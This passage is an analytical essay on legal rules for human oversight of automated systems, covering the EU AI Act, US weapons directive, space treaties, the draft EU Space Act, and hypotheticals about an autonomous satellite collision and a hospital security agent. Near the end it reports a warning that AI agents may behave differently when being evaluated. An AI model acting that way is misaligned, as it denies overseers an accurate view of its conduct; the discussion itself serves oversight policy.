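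The duties in Article 14 do not apply yet, even to systems that are clearly covered. They were due to start in August 2026, but an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

One argument for the cybersecurity exclusion is that defenders who have to document and certify a detection model before using it may lose time to attackers, who do neither. But the recital does not distinguish between a model that ranks alerts and an agent that can shut down a server, although a mistake by the agent can do far more harm.

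### "Appropriate levels of human judgment" in the US directive

US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, last updated in January 2023, requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

The directive doesn't specify the appropriate level. In a 2018 paper for the United Nations talks on autonomous weapons, the United States explained that the right level depends on the weapon, the kind of warfare and the software's function. A commander may exercise judgment by choosing where, when and against what kind of target to send a weapon, which then selects individual targets without further approval. The directive therefore doesn't ban weapons that operate without human involvement at the moment of firing.

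Most of its concrete duties come earlier. Developers must test the weapon in realistic conditions, including against an adversary who tries to interfere with it. The weapon must keep to the time and area that the commander intended. If it can't, it must end the attack or ask for more instructions. Senior officials must review many autonomous weapons before development starts and again before units receive them, unless a waiver or exemption applies.

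The directive doesn't cover cyber capabilities, unarmed platforms, or systems that aren't weapons. It therefore doesn't apply to a satellite that only moves away from a threat, or to the software that proposes battle plans to Air Force staff. An offensive AI agent that breaks into a foreign satellite's control network wouldn't need review under the directive either, although other US rules and the laws of war would still apply.

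The directive exempts some weapons from senior review if they use non-lethal, non-physical force against equipment. A satellite that automatically jams another satellite could qualify, though the general duty to allow human judgment would still apply. The exemption makes sense for jamming a roadside bomb, because no government will treat that as an attack on its forces. But in orbit, a false alarm that leads one state to jam another's satellite could start a conflict even if the jamming damages nothing.

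### Governments answer for private satellites

Under Article VI of the 1967 Outer Space Treaty, states are responsible for their national activities in space, including those of private companies. A company's activities require "authorization and continuing supervision" by the appropriate state. In practice, governments do this with licences, conditions and reports, such as the reports SpaceX files with its American regulator. The treaty doesn't require an official to watch individual manoeuvres, or the company to have a person approve them.

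A separate rule, in the 1972 Liability Convention, makes the "launching state" liable for damage. This can be the state that launches an object, the state that procures the launch, or the state whose territory or facility is used, so a satellite often has more than one. If a falling satellite damages a house, a launching state must pay whether or not anyone made a mistake. If the satellite damages another satellite in orbit, the state pays only if the damage was its fault or the fault of people for whom it is responsible.

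The 1972 convention doesn't define fault, and its drafters could assume that a person decided on each manoeuvre. Tricco and colleagues ask who is at fault when AI makes that decision instead, and whether it might be the state of the developer who trained the software. They leave the question open because their paper is mainly about data and cybersecurity.

The lack of a person at the moment of the manoeuvre may matter less than it seems, because people chose the threshold, tested the software, decided which data to trust and switched the system on. A claimant could look for fault in any of those decisions. Showing that a decision was unreasonable is harder, since operators choose their own thresholds and no binding international rule determines who should move. State practice offers little guidance. After the Iridium and Cosmos satellites collided in 2009, neither the American nor the Russian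 government publicly pursued a claim under the convention.

### What the EU Space Act would change

The European Commission proposed an EU Space Act in June 2025 to set common rules on safety, cybersecurity and debris. The most detailed text on collision avoidance is a compromise draft of 30 March 2026 from the Council of the European Union (2026), where the member states' governments negotiate. *Sustainability in Orbit*, an analysis by the Austrian law firm E+H, compares this draft with the Commission's version, which left the traffic rules almost entirely unwritten.

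European operators would have to subscribe to a free collision-avoidance service run by a designated EU body, and satellites that fly above 400 km would have to be able to manoeuvre. If two manoeuvrable satellites are in danger of colliding and both are registered with the service, the draft sets out these steps:

1. The service alerts the operators, who try to agree on a manoeuvre within a reasonable time.
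2. If they can't agree, the service recommends one, using a standard that European standards bodies have yet to write.
3. The manoeuvre has to give the greatest weight to protecting crewed spacecraft, avoid creating unreasonable new risks, and bring the collision risk to at least ten times below the threshold for acting. With a threshold of 1 in 10,000, the remaining risk could be no more than 1 in 100,000.

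If only one operator is registered, the service tries to contact the other. If that fails, it recommends a manoeuvre to the registered operator alone.

The standard could deal with a problem that OneWeb and SpaceX faced in 2021, when the operator that needed more time to prepare had to move its satellite. Its criteria would include each satellite's ability to manoeuvre, its age, how critical its mission is and whether it belongs to a constellation. The Council draft also notes that two operators who respond differently to the same alert could cause the collision they are trying to avoid.

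The draft explicitly allows automatic avoidance. An operator without an automatic system would have to share planned manoeuvres a day in advance, while an operator with one would share them "as soon as possible". No clause on collision avoidance requires a person to approve a manoeuvre. However, the avoidance service would need a human contact available within an hour at any time of day, and an operator in low orbit would need one who can respond within eight hours.

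The proposed eight-hour deadline is too long for the fastest cases. In the encounter that SpaceX described in its Stargaze announcement, the other satellite changed course five hours before the closest approach. An operator could meet the deadline and still reply three hours after the satellites had passed each other. The deadline suits conjunctions that develop over days, such as the one between Aeolus and Starlink 44. For course changes made shortly before the closest approach, the automatic systems would need a way to exchange plans directly, as in the Starling tests.

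The Council draft leaves private suppliers of collision warnings out of the act's scope, so they would have no direct duties under it, according to the law firm Gleiss Lutz. The operator would have to choose a supplier that meets the technical requirements. The rules for foreign satellites also look weak. Non-EU companies that sell space services in the EU would have to register and could face fines, but E+H points out that the procedure for unregistered operators depends on someone answering the EU service's call.

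None of this is law yet. On 19 November 2026, a European Parliament committee adopted its position by 72 votes to one, with two abstentions, and backed talks with the Council (WH Partners, *One Small Step For The EU Space Act*, 2026; The Brussels Times, *MEPs back EU ‘Space Act’ as orbital congestion doubles in three years*). Andrius Kubilius, the EU commissioner for defence and space, had hoped for an agreement in the second half of 2026 (Agence Europe, *Member States note progress on Space Act*). The act was still under negotiation when he met an Italian minister on 3 December, and the ministry announced neither a final text nor a date for adoption (LSDI, *EU Space Act, Urso incontra Kubilius*).

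Under the Council draft, the rules would apply three years after they enter into force, which realistically means about 2030 at the earliest. Some satellites already in design would have eight years instead.

Governments also disagree about satellites with both civilian and military uses. Kubilius wants them to meet the same technical requirements as other satellites, because they create the same risk of collisions and debris. The Council of the European Union's *Regulation on the safety, resilience and sustainability of space activities* (2026), a progress report from May, lists exemptions for these satellites among the unresolved issues.

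### An automatic manoeuvre that ends in a collision

Suppose a French company's satellite, launched from Florida, detects a conjunction at night and changes course by itself. A Japanese company's satellite makes a routine correction at the same time, and the two collide.

No international rule required the French company to have a person approve the manoeuvre. France had to authorise and supervise the company, which it could do by examining the software before granting a licence and by requiring reports on failures. The AI Act would probably not apply, particularly if the software used a fixed threshold.

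Japan could bring a claim against the United States, as the country of launch, and probably against France, for procuring the launch. Japan would have to show fault. The strongest evidence might be that the French company had not published its planned path, had ignored a message or had never tested what its software does when the other satellite also moves. France could answer that the Japanese company had not announced its correction either. If France had to pay, its own space law would let it seek the money from the French company.

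With the Space Act in force, Japan could also point to the steps the French company should have followed. A company that rejected the EU service's recommendation without a good reason would be easier to blame, while one that followed it would have a strong defence. The act could help define fault in this way even though it is not a treaty and would not bind Japan. According to the Council's progress report, member states want to know how the act would affect their liability under the space treaties.

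Some of the harm would have no legal remedy. The convention covers injuries and damage to property, so no state could claim compensation merely because the fragments had made an orbit more dangerous. If a fragment destroyed another satellite ten years later, the satellite owner's government would first have to prove where the fragment came from.

### An agent that disconnects a hospital server

Suppose an AI agent at a hospital in the EU detects large encrypted transfers at two in the morning and disconnects the server that holds patients' medication records. The transfers were the nightly backup. Doctors work without the records for three hours, and a patient receives a drug she is allergic to.

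The AI Act's oversight duties would almost certainly not apply, even after December 2027. The EU's general cybersecurity law, the NIS2 directive, covers most larger hospitals. It requires their management to approve and oversee measures against cyber risks, and allows managers to be held liable if they don't. But it doesn't require a person to approve a disconnection. The six agencies' guidance advises this, but the hospital doesn't have to follow it.

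NIS2 requires hospitals to give an early warning of significant incidents within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72. Its definition of an incident includes events that make data or services unavailable, so a hospital may have to report a serious outage caused by its own defences as it would an attack.

The patient could sue the hospital under national law. The hospital might be at fault for letting the agent disconnect such an important server, or for having no backup copy of the medication list on the wards. She might also have a claim against the agent's manufacturer under the EU's new Product Liability Directive, which treats software as a product and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. She would have to show that the agent was defective and that the defect caused her injury, but not that the manufacturer was negligent.

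A false alarm doesn't prove a defect, because even an accurate detector produces mostly false alarms when attacks are rare, and the manufacturer may have warned the hospital about this. The claim would be stronger if the agent had ignored a setting that protected the server, or if the product gave the hospital no quick way to reconnect it. The directive doesn't cover the hospital's own business losses, so the hospital would have to rely on its contract with the manufacturer, which may limit compensation.

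The hospital could also be at fault if it requires approval, nobody answers the phone, and ransomware encrypts the records. The records may then be unavailable for far more than three hours. None of these rules specifies which risk the hospital should take. It can reduce both by keeping a separate read-only copy of the records and letting the agent cut the server's outside connections first, which may stop data theft while doctors keep using the records.

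### Does mandatory approval become a formality?

A law requiring a person to approve every serious automated action could close these gaps. The objection is that approval would soon become a formality, as it would for Starlink's manoeuvres. The law would then make matters worse by slowing the response and giving people someone to blame for a decision the software had effectively made.

Supporters of oversight can reply that, instead of focusing on the moment of approval, the law can require the organisation to test the software before use, log what it does, and keep the power to stop it. The US directive already emphasises testing and review, and the AI Act requires deployers of high-risk systems to keep logs for at least six months. An inspector can check whether tests took place and logs exist far more easily than whether an analyst was paying attention.

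These duties can also become formalities. The six agencies warn that agents' logs can be too long and repetitive to search easily for useful information, and that agents may behave differently when they are being evaluated. Tests therefore need to resemble ordinary work. An inspector could plant harmful requests among an analyst's real ones, with a safeguard that prevents the software from carrying them out. If the analyst approves 18 of the 20 planted requests, the approval step provides little protection.

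Being able to stop the software is useful only if someone has planned what happens next. Article 14 refers to a "safe state", but stopping the software may not produce one. A satellite that stops avoiding collisions stays on its path, and an agent that halts after disconnecting a server leaves it disconnected. SpaceX used the ability to stop well in 2021, when it switched off one satellite's automatic avoidance so that OneWeb could move its own satellite safely. A rule could require operators to specify what state the system will be in after a stop, who will take over, and how quickly.

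Human approval is still worth requiring for actions that are rare and hard to reverse, if there is time for it. If a hospital's agent needs approval twice a month to disconnect a server, an analyst can call the ward each time to find out what depends on it. But nobody will make 50 calls a day about isolating laptops, so the hospital would do better to let the agent isolate them without approval, within a set limit.
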